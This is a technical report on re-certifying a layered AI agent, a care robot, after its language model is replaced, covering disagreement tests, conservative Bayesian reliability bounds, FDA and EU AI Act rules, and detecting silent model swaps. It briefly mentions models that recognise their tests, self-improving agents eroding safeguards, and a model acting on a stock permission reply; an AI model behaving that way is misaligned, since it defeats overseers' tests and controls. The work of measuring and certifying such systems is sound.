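For a layered agent, a disagreement test is most useful when the operator replaces a checker but keeps the planner. Suppose the care robot's user layer gets a new model. The tester applies the new checker to every plan in the old logs and counts the runs in which any of its outputs, including speed limits and forbidden zones, differs from the recorded one. Up to the first difference, a run with the new checker would have gone exactly as recorded. So if at most 1% of runs contain a difference, the new checker can change the share of runs with any given outcome by at most 1 percentage point.

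That figure limits the change in every layer's satisfaction rate, every co-failure rate and the probability of a safe run, so the robot's 82.6% could fall no lower than 81.6%. The conditional rates can move slightly more because they are shares of fewer runs. For the operational layer, which is judged on the 95% of runs in which the user guarantee held, the limit is 1/0.95, or 1.05 points. The test needs only logs that represent current use and a checker that always gives the same output for the same plan, so it can be run without the robot or labels.

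Even for a checker, 1% is a demanding standard. Usama and Qadir compared ten publicly available fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that 6 to 14% of decisions had changed. At those rates, the operator has to label disagreements, and at the upper end a direct test of the new checker would probably take less work. A checker built on a different provider's model may disagree even more often, which the operator can find out with a few hundred recorded plans.

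In Gonuguntla's experiments with software agents, replacing the planner with a different model changed the first action from the recorded one in about three quarters of runs. With that much disagreement, the failure rate could change by up to about 75 percentage points, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Labelling only the disagreements would save just a quarter of the labels, and each label would require a complete new run. Agreement also becomes rarer as plans get longer. If two planners agree on each step 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, they agree on all of a ten-step plan only about 60% of the time.

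Comparing the guards' verdicts instead of the plans works only when both guards have judged the same plan. The bound on the difference depends on equal answers having equal losses, and two different plans with the same verdict may not be equally safe. If the guard allows both the old planner's plan and the new planner's, it may have been right to allow one and wrong to allow the other.

Plans written in ordinary language are also harder to certify, judging by Usama and Qadir's test on open-ended chat. They gave models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and had another language model judge whether the substance of each reply had changed. Regrouping the requests was enough to change the substance of 21% of the replies from an unchanged Qwen and 11% of those from an unchanged Llama, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long text can alter everything after it. Updates without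 anchoring changed 40 to 51% of replies, and anchored ones changed 23 to 40%. No update could be certified to change at most 5% of replies, or even 10%. The judge's error rate is unknown, so these percentages are rough, but they are far above any tolerance a safety certificate could use.

Two models are easier to compare if the agent writes its plans in a fixed format. The tester can then treat two plans as equal if they have the same rooms, order, speed and tools, provided that nothing left out affects safety. Differences in wording no longer count, though real differences, such as another route, still do.

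Neither Balachandran nor Usama and Qadir tested a layered agent. Balachandran cites providers silently replacing a model as a reason for his work, but every update in his experiments, and in Usama and Qadir's, modifies an existing model. Their results support re-certifying a retrained, compressed or lightly fine-tuned guard by comparing it with the old one. A new backbone in the planner still requires new runs.

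## Software replaced by a version thought to be better

An operator whose agent has worked safely for years will want to use that record to reduce the number of new runs needed after the backbone is replaced. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems face the same question when a power plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor. The task and the plant stay the same, and everyone expects the new version to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much evidence the old record provides about the new version.

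Regulators already accept "no worse than before" as an informal argument. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as its predecessor. The EU's code of practice for AI models relaxes a duty to publish safety summaries when a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Littlewood and colleagues' method requires a number for the belief that the new version is no worse, but they knew of no case in which an assessor had given one.

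### Two unknown failure rates

Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the old and the new system fail on a random request. The assessor knows neither, but states two beliefs:

P(p_old ≤ L) = 1 − α

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c.

The limit L and the doubt α come from the old system's record. For example, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees about 4,600 runs without a failure can be 99% sure that the old failure rate is at most 0.1%, which gives L = 0.1% and α = 1%. The assessor's confidence that the replacement is no worse than the old system is c.

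An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require the assessor to give a probability to every possible pair of failure rates, and few people could defend those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can justify. Its answer is the least favourable one given by any prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

### The least favourable prior

If the old system meets its limit and the new one is no worse, then the new one meets the limit too. Both conditions hold with probability at least c − α. The stated beliefs guarantee nothing about the remaining probability, which is

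w = 1 − c + α.

Before any tests, the least favourable prior therefore assigns probability w to the new system failing on every request, and probability 1 − w to it failing at exactly the rate L. With c = 90% and the values above, w is 11%, and the chance that the next request fails is 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001, or 11.1%.

Clean tests rule out a system that always fails, so the search has to find a different bad case. Littlewood and colleagues prove that after n clean tests the expected failure rate of the new system is at most

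S = [w z (1 − z)^n + (1 − w) L (1 − L)^n] / [w (1 − z)^n + (1 − w)(1 − L)^n],

where z is the failure rate that makes S as large as possible. It satisfies z = (1 + nS)/(n + 1). In words, the worst case is a mixture of a system exactly as good as the old limit and a system that is bad, but not so bad that the tests would probably have exposed it. The result requires c to exceed α and the tests to be independent.

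With ten clean tests, z is 9.56%. A system that fails this often still has a 37% chance of passing all ten, so

S = (0.11 × 0.0956 × 0.366 + 0.89 × 0.001 × 0.990) / (0.11 × 0.366 + 0.89 × 0.990) = 0.51%.

The table shows how this expected failure rate changes with the tests, the assessor's confidence and the old system's record. Littlewood and colleagues give most of the values for 90% and 99% confidence, and the others follow from their formula. In the last column, the old system has about 46,000 clean runs instead of 4,600, so L is 0.01%.

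| Clean tests of the new system | c = 50%, L = 0.1% | c = 90%, L = 0.1% | c = 99%, L = 0.1% | c = 90%, L = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 0.129% | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.103% | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.010% |

A longer record from the old system barely helps if the new system hasn't been tested. Ten times as many clean runs of the old system lower the expected failure rate only from 11.1% to 11.0%, because nearly all of that rate comes from doubt about the replacement. After 1,000 clean tests of the new system, that doubt is mostly gone, and the longer record lowers the expected failure rate by a factor of seven.

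No number of clean tests can bring the result below L. The assessor has said that the old system probably meets its limit, but hasn't said how likely it is to be much better, so the worst case always includes a new system that fails exactly at the limit. An assessor who ignored the old system and gave equal prior probability to every failure rate would get 1/(n + 2), which is 8.3% after ten clean tests, 0.1% after 1,000 and 0.01% after 10,000. Compared with these figures, using the old record gives a much lower result after a few tests but a higher one after many. The second assessor's figures are less reliable than this comparison suggests, though, because nothing justifies treating every failure rate as equally likely.

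One way to remove the floor is to argue that the old system may contain no faults. If the assessor gives this a probability of 50% and keeps c at 90%, the expected rate after 10,000 clean tests falls to 0.0037%. That belief is reasonable for a few lines of code that compare a robot's speed with a limit, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

### Why the old record is not a safe starting point

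Littlewood and colleagues show that even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one would be too optimistic to use the distribution of the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one and update it with the new tests. This approach looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

In one of their examples, the old failure rate averages 0.1%, and c is 100%. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives the new system an expected failure rate of 0.0009%. The least favourable prior gives 0.0026%, about three times as high.

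The difference comes from the cases in which the old system was bad. The shortcut assumes that the new system is equally bad in those cases, so the clean tests make them very unlikely, and most of the remaining probability goes to excellent systems. But "no worse" also allows the new system to be somewhat better than a bad predecessor, just good enough to pass the tests. The tests do little to reduce the probability of such mediocre systems, which leaves less for the excellent ones.

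### When a longer record counts against the new system

A certificate states a limit and a level of confidence in it, but an expected failure rate does not provide that level of confidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, therefore search for the lowest confidence in a limit that the assessor's beliefs allow. Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another, so the search has to start again when the claim is about confidence in a limit instead of the expected failure rate.

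The 2021 paper also extends the comparison to a system that stays the same but moves to an environment believed to be no more demanding. This belief can be wrong too. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's flights were more demanding for the unit.

In one example, a company has driven its autonomous cars in one city without a fatal accident and wants to start in another. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in the new city is at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles. It is already 90% confident that the rate in each city is at most a hundredth of that, and 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the cars than the old one. The next table shows how many miles the company needs to drive in the new city without a fatal accident, calculated with Salako and colleagues' formula.

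| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| Record not used | 75 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old record can reduce the required driving by more than three quarters, but once that record exceeds about 460 million miles, the requirement rises again. Under the stated beliefs, there is a 5% probability that the new city is more dangerous. This could happen precisely when the cars are almost perfect in the old city, and the rate in the new city could then just miss the target. The longer the old record, the stronger the evidence that the cars are almost perfect there rather than merely meeting the goal, so this possibility receives more weight.

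Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this worst case. They reply that an absurd worst case is a reason to re-examine the evidence, because the assessor may have left out a belief they could justify. For example, the assessor might be able to justify believing that the chance of an improvement is the same whether the old failure rate was high or low. Adding this belief for three ranges of the old rate reduces the number of clean miles needed when the old record is very long, though that number still rises eventually. They also warn against choosing whichever set of beliefs gives the most favourable result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

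For language models, the worry behind the absurd case is partly reasonable. The better the old model's record on some failure, the easier it is for a successor to be worse. Salako and colleagues make the related point that improved development methods produce better software on average, but the old system may have been an unusually good product of a worse process. An assessor should therefore choose c separately for each predecessor.

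### Clean tests that are not independent

Each calculation so far treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. In their model, x is the probability that any one test fails, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

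(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x for any n. A system with x = 1% would then have a 99% chance of passing a million tests.

Even a small suspicion that failures cluster changes the result. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.001%, wants to claim that it is at most 0.01%, and assigns a 5% probability to clustering. The lowest confidence in the claim consistent with these beliefs rises to 90% after about 36,000 clean tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 9% after 500,000. If the assessor had been certain that the tests were independent, it would have been more than 99.9% after 100,000 clean tests.

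The decline occurs because even a system that meets the 0.001% goal should fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests. A record of that length with no failures fits better with a test that the system cannot fail. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy test cases and a checker that misses failures as possible causes. In another paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they find that an assessor can be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because isolated failures show that failures do not all occur together.

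For language models, the equivalent problems are a model that recognises its tests and a judge that misses one kind of violation. More runs of the same test cannot reveal either problem. A tester can check the judge by planting known violations in some traces, but detecting a model that recognises its tests requires a different test.

### How confident can an operator be in a new language model?

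The method was developed for nuclear protection software and autonomous vehicles, so applying it to language models is an inference. The arithmetic carries over easily. Suppose an operator is 99% sure that the old agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs, and wants to be 95% sure that the new one fails in at most 1%. In the worst case, the new agent's failure rate is exactly 0.1% with probability c − α, and just above 1% otherwise. After n clean runs, the operator's confidence in the 1% limit is

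(1 − w) × 0.999^n / [(1 − w) × 0.999^n + w × 0.99^n].

Setting this to 95% gives the number of runs required.

| Confidence that the new agent is no worse | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 330 |
| 80% | 179 |
| 90% | 95 |
| 95% | 22 |
| 99% | 0 |

The clean-record formula, which ignores the old agent, requires 299 runs for the same limit. The old record saves about two thirds of those runs if c is 90%, and none if c is 50%. If c were 99%, the operator would not have to test the new agent, and the certificate would depend entirely on the old record and an opinion about the update.

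Salako and colleagues suggest limiting c by how often similar updates have made things worse. An assessor who starts with no opinion and has seen k updates, none of which increased the failure rate, can assign a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) that the next one will be no worse. Eight such updates give 90%, 18 give 95% and 98 give 99%. The earlier updates must have been of the same kind, and the operator must have measured each one well enough to know that it was no worse.

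A company that fine-tunes the same model every week with the same procedure could collect such a history within months. Developers can also aim a fine-tune at a particular failure, much as programmers fix a bug. Littlewood and colleagues suggest c = 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, reasoning that a fix is more likely to help than harm. That value would apply only to the failure the developer meant to reduce. Narrow updates often change decisions outside their declared scope, so the operator would need separate evidence for every other failure in the certificate.

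The relevant history for a new backbone is much shorter. AISI's comparison of successive models covers six updates. Three raised the measured attack rate and three lowered it. The same rule therefore gives c = 50%, at which the old record does not reduce the number of runs needed. Six updates from two developers are weak evidence about any other failure, but they certainly do not justify c = 90%.

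Higher benchmark scores add little to this. Developers rarely release a successor that scores worse, so nearly all updates come with better scores, whether or not they are safer. Suppose that scores rise in 95% of the updates that are no worse on the failure in question and in 90% of those that are worse. Seeing a higher score should then raise c from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

A benchmark would be better evidence if its scores had tracked this failure across many earlier models. It would also need enough cases to detect the failure. A rise from 80% to 85% on 500 coding tasks gives no direct information about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

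The claim must also be about the whole agent. Littlewood and colleagues note that a new component can meet its own specification better than the old one and still make the system less reliable, if the specification misrepresents what the system needs. Similarly, a planner that writes fewer bad plans can make the agent fail more often if the safety layers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the old planner writes a bad plan in 10% of runs and the layers miss 5% of those, so the agent fails in 0.5% of runs. If the new planner writes bad plans in only 5% of runs but the layers miss 20% of them, the agent fails in 1% of runs, twice the old rate.

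A high c is easiest to justify when the change leaves the model unchanged. If an engineer adds an independent monitor that can only prevent unsafe actions, the new system fails only on requests where the old one also failed. Salako and colleagues consider this a very strong argument, though possible mistakes in the addition itself leave some doubt. For an agent, the argument works best if the monitor ends the run, because a monitor that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else can lead to an action that the old agent would never have taken.

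### Is a doubtful record better than none?

Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, a record of past use counts as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues disagree with this rule. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but say that this is rare, and that after such a change the old evidence is "still relevant, but a little less so". Discarding it wastes information that is hard to replace, especially when the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing. With their method, the assessor keeps the evidence and states the doubt as a number that others can dispute.

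This argument works well for conventional software and for small, repeated fine-tunes. It is weaker for a new backbone, because large changes in failure rates are not rare among the few successive models compared so far. The published formulas for replaced systems also assume that the new system passes every test. Salako and Muhammad allow for failures, but only for a single system without a predecessor. An agent that fails even once in its new runs therefore needs either an extension of the method or an ordinary test that ignores the old record.

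Asking for a numerical confidence in the update is useful even when nobody can justify a high one. If a provider claims that 22 clean runs are enough because the old agent was so reliable, the operator can reply that this requires 95% confidence in the update, and ask for the 18 earlier updates that would support it. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which an assessor works out which assumptions an optimistic claim requires. For the 1% limit above, the old record reduces the number of runs needed only when c exceeds about 57%.

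An operator can also gather evidence while the new model is in use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) proposes introducing a new type of system gradually, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage and safe operation at one scale supports the move to the next. For an agent, this could mean giving the new model a small share of the requests at first. Because these runs come from the new agent in real use, the operator can count them as evidence without assuming anything about the old agent.

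## Legal rules for changes approved in advance

For some products, the law determines which updates need a new assessment. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In the EU, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the AI Act. Both regimes exempt certain changes the maker described in the original assessment. These exemptions work well for a model the maker retrains, but poorly for a new language model from a supplier.

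### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and the tests that each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without asking again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. For devices that contain AI, the details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's 2025 edition, which is the current one, recommends the same three parts:

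- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It states the acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance, and how the maker will keep the test data away from the model's developers.
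- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

Planned changes must not alter the device's intended use. The FDA lists three kinds of change that may be suitable: retraining to improve measured performance, accepting inputs from new sources, and adapting the device to a particular group among the patients it already serves. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. If the maker departs from the plan without a new submission, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

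The FDA recommends comparing each modified version with the original device as well as with the version before it, which guards against bio-creep.

The rule on failed tests is easier to abuse. If a modified device fails a test, the maker should record the failure and drop the change, unless an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, in which case the maker may test again. Retesting is reasonable if a cable was loose. But if the maker always finds a reason to repeat a failed test once, a bad update with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 9.75% chance of passing overall.

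### A patient monitor

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate has to fall significantly, and the sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm) has to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

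The FDA does not set the numbers. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points. The maker must then show that the new version catches more than 87%. If it catches 179 of 200 test emergencies, or 89.5%, the lower limit at 97.5% confidence is about 84%, and the maker can't release the update. If it catches 895 of 1,000, also 89.5%, the limit is about 87.4%, and the update passes as long as the false-alarm rate has also fallen. The maker then changes the label, informs users and files the results, without an FDA review of the new version.

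In another scenario, retraining leaves both rates unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The update passes every planned test, but the maker wants to advertise the new ability and needs a new submission to do so, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

The maker must also follow the planned test method. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change but cannot use the reference standard (the source of the correct answers) named in the protocol. Using a different one requires a new submission. By the same logic, a maker whose protocol names a language model as the judge of test runs could not replace that judge without a new submission, even if the agent under test was exactly as planned.

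### A new language model from a supplier

Amir Khan of the FDA said in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the guidance applies to generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. None of the guidance's examples involves a third-party language model.

The nearest example is software that assesses skin lesions from photographs, whose maker wants to support more smartphones and tablets. The plan sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance for the updated software, so the maker does not need a new submission for each phone or tablet that meets them. A device maker could try to write a similar plan that accepts any new language model meeting a specification. But a few numbers, such as resolution, describe most of what matters about a camera, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The plan would have to rely almost entirely on the performance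 test, which would need to cover failures that the old model never showed.

In August 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), how manufacturers can detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. The paper sets no requirements and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

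Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for such changes that range from internal documentation to prior authorisation. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that a modified device would be benchmarked again on the same capabilities as before. Repeating the tests would reveal a decline in anything they measured the first time, but could miss a new behaviour, such as GPT-6 Astra's tendency to request permission and act on a stock reply.

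A technical control could be as simple as asking the model the same 300 multiple-choice questions every day. Judging by Usama and Qadir's measurements, grouping requests differently can change about 1% of an unchanged model's answers, so about three answers would differ on an ordinary day. An alarm triggered by nine or more changed answers would go off by mistake on about 0.4% of days and have a 97% chance of catching an update that changed 5% of answers. The alarm would show only that something had changed, and the maker would still have to find out whether the device was safe.

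The FDA also proposes voluntary master files, in which model developers would give it confidential information to use when reviewing devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

There are few precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device with generative AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, a vendor's report, describes a clearance that includes a change control plan. It quotes the consultant Yujan Shrestha, who called the clearance a "cage built around" the language model rather than an authorisation of the model itself. If this description is accurate, the maker's evidence is mainly about the controls around the model. But how often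 those controls fail also depends on the model's outputs, unless the maker has shown that they work for every possible output.

### Substantial modification in the EU

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the same organisation continues to use it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

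Replacing an agent's language model can change its behaviour at least as much as a new operating system, so an unplanned replacement would probably require a new assessment in many cases. The wording leaves some doubt because the recital covers a change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance is affected. Under the narrower wording of the definition, a provider has to do much of the testing before it knows whether it needs a new assessment.

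Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation (full wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*). The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, which does not fit an engineer replacing the language model by hand.

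The Act's definition excludes any change planned in the first assessment, whether or not the system learns, so a provider could also argue that a planned backbone replacement is exempt. Nobody can assess the performance of a model that does not exist yet, which weakens this argument. A weekly fine-tune of a guard, with fixed limits on its error rates, is a much better candidate for exemption.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

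### When a developer must update its safety report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models applies to the model's developer rather than the maker of a product that uses it. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, such as helping with large-scale cyberattacks, signatories write a safety and security report for the EU's AI Office.

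Signatories must update this report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Such grounds include further training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that earlier tests were misleading. If a signatory undermines the case by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

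This is a better trigger than a version number, but the developer is the first to judge its own model. The report also covers large-scale risks rather than the failure rate of a particular agent, so an update could double the number of plans that send a care robot into bedrooms during rest hours without giving the developer any reason to revise the report.

The three sets of rules compare as follows.

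| | FDA change control plan | Article 43(4) exemption | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Fixed | Fixed | Can vary, but a material change may require an update |
| Performance limits | Fixed in the plan | Provider determines the changes in performance at the first assessment | Developer sets criteria for acceptable risk |
| Test method | Fixed in the protocol | Article 43(4) prescribes none | Can vary |
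| What may change | Model weights, inputs and some uses, as described in the plan | What the system learns, as described in the documentation | The model, with a new report if its safety case no longer holds |
| Who is responsible | Device maker | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of the general-purpose model |

### Who is responsible when the supplier changes the model?

Suppose the care robot counts as a high-risk system in the EU and the supplier of its backbone releases a new version. The company that sells the robot under its own name is the provider and has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. The care home is the deployer, which must use the robot as instructed and monitor how it works.

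Article 25 of the Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. A home that replaces the robot's language model on its own could therefore become responsible for the robot's conformity assessment.

The supplier does not have to certify the robot, but the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them. It also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. Neither duty clearly guarantees advance notice of every update, so the robot's provider should require such notice in the contract, along with the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

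Device makers in the United States have a similar problem. In November 2024 an FDA advisory committee recommended that they report error rates and the repeatability of their results, but noted that this may be difficult when someone else owns the model.

### Failures that occur together

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 43(4) calls for conditional satisfaction rates or co-failure rates, but the FDA recommends testing the whole device after each change, including the effects on other software and on hardware. This test will detect a change in the joint rate if the maker counts safe runs of the whole device, but not if the acceptance criteria only cover the layers separately.

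The guidance comes closest to co-failure in a question about imperfect reference standards. It asks whether errors in the reference are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. Suppose the device gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 10% of cases and the reference is wrong in 5%. The test counts an error whenever the two disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured error rate is

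0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%.

If the device is also wrong in every case where the reference is wrong, the two disagree in only 5% of cases, and the device appears to make half as many errors as it does. A new model that shares more of its judge's mistakes can therefore get a better score without being more accurate.

### Too loose or too heavy?

In a 2020 article cited in the FDA's guidance, Sara Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators look too narrowly at the product and should take a "system view" that includes the people and the setting around the software. The recommendation to test the entire device partly addresses this criticism, but a device can pass and still do harm if, for example, nurses begin to trust its alarms too much after an update.

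Usama and Qadir note that both exemptions assume an update changes behaviour only where its maker said it would, and they know of no earlier method that could show this for language models. The FDA's tests would catch changes outside the declared scope only if those changes made a measured result worse. The rules could loosen further, since the FDA asks in the discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for close monitoring afterwards.

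Companies have mostly complained that the rules are too restrictive. Some companies that commented on the FDA's draft guidance asked for more kinds of change to be eligible, and the FDA added some to the final version. In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause of the AI Act's main duties. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems a year later.

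The complaint about cost is strongest for products that depend on a supplier's model. If the supplier releases a new version every two months and each one counts as a substantial modification, the product's provider faces six conformity assessments a year. The provider may keep an old model instead, which is not always safer. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid a new assessment would have meant missing GPT-6 Astra's stronger resistance to jailbreaks, though switching without an assessment could have made the product more dangerous, given how Astra behaved in AISI's scenarios.

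## A re-certification of the care robot step by step

Suppose the care home requires that at least 80% of the robot's sessions meet all three guarantees, where a session is everything the robot does in response to one instruction. A real home would demand far more, but with the illustrative rates used so far the old model reaches only 82.6%. When the supplier replaces the language model, the home could proceed in six steps:

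1. Notice that the model has changed.
2. List the certified numbers that the change affects.
3. Restrict the robot, or go back to the old model, until a new certificate exists.
4. Run fresh sessions with the new model.
5. Compute a new lower bound on the share of safe sessions.
6. Release the model or roll it back, and keep monitoring.

This procedure combines published parts, but no published study appears to have tested all of it on a layered agent. Bensalem and colleagues call incremental re-certification of multi-layer systems an open problem. In their survey of learned world models, Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of systems that keep changing.

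*Masked Erosion* (2026) is the closest partial test. It examines how self-improving agents lose safeguards that seem redundant, and what happens when someone then installs a different model. Measurements of the new model predicted the harm in each of 11 final configurations. The average error for Qwen3-30B was about a third of the error from assuming the same harm in every configuration, and for Qwen3-8B it was about 70% of that error. The result supports taking fresh measurements on the new model, but it covers only one of the six steps.

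### Noticing a silent replacement

If the supplier announces the new model, the first step takes no work. For silent changes, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the model's answers. The operator sends the same prompts to the model several times before and after a suspected change. The test then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is

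D = similarity within the old set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets,

where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average and answers from different sets match in 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

Chance alone can make the distance D greater than zero, so the software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes D. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, with a new random split each time. If the original D exceeds 95% of the recomputed values, the operator concludes that the model has changed.

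With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time. It almost always detected a completely different model, but only about 75% of the time for some pairs within the Llama family. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

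Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights.

A daily test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. The operator can repeat a positive test with fresh answers and act only if both are positive, which reduces false alarms to about one in 400 days if the tests are independent. This also lowers the chance of catching a typical change on a given day from 77% to 60%. The operator can't get fresh answers from the old model after it is replaced, so they should store several thousand in advance.

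*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results, with the test detecting compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model that ran on different serving software. These distances are a false alarm for a user checking whether a provider is cheating, but the care home has more reason to investigate them because it certified the serving software as part of the system.

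Silent changes seem common enough to justify the effort. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method of detecting them, which involves requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. The researchers queried 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They asked two providers about the changes. Both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly.

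Neither method can show whether the robot has become more dangerous. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their programming accuracy. *AgentAssay* (2026) measures the agent's behaviour more directly. It reduces each trace to a short list of numbers, a "behavioral fingerprint", and compares the averages before and after a change. If the fingerprints vary in about five independent ways, its formula implies that roughly 100 old and 100 new traces give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. But a fingerprint can also change because the robot has become safer, so a detected change only means that the home should move to the next step.

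### Operating without a certificate

The second step is quick because the same list applies to every new backbone. All the rates need new evidence, while the contracts, formulas and any worst-case proof carry over if the tools and interfaces are unchanged. The home only has to check whether a safety layer or the judge of the test sessions also runs on the replaced model.

Until the new evidence is available, the safest way to keep the robot working is usually to return to the old model. Its certificate still holds if the supplier can restore exactly the same version and the instructions and surroundings have not changed. If the home has also changed its rules, the old certificate does not show that the robot is safe under the new ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes a replay of 72 programs that had passed every test under an old set of access rules. Under the new rules,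 37 were still correct, 20 were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways.

The robot's memory can also undermine a rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term memory among the standard parts of an agent, along with hooks for undoing actions and channels through which a person can take over. If the new model has written notes about the residents for a week before the rollback, the old model will act on notes that were not part of its tests. The home should therefore restore the old memory together with the old model.

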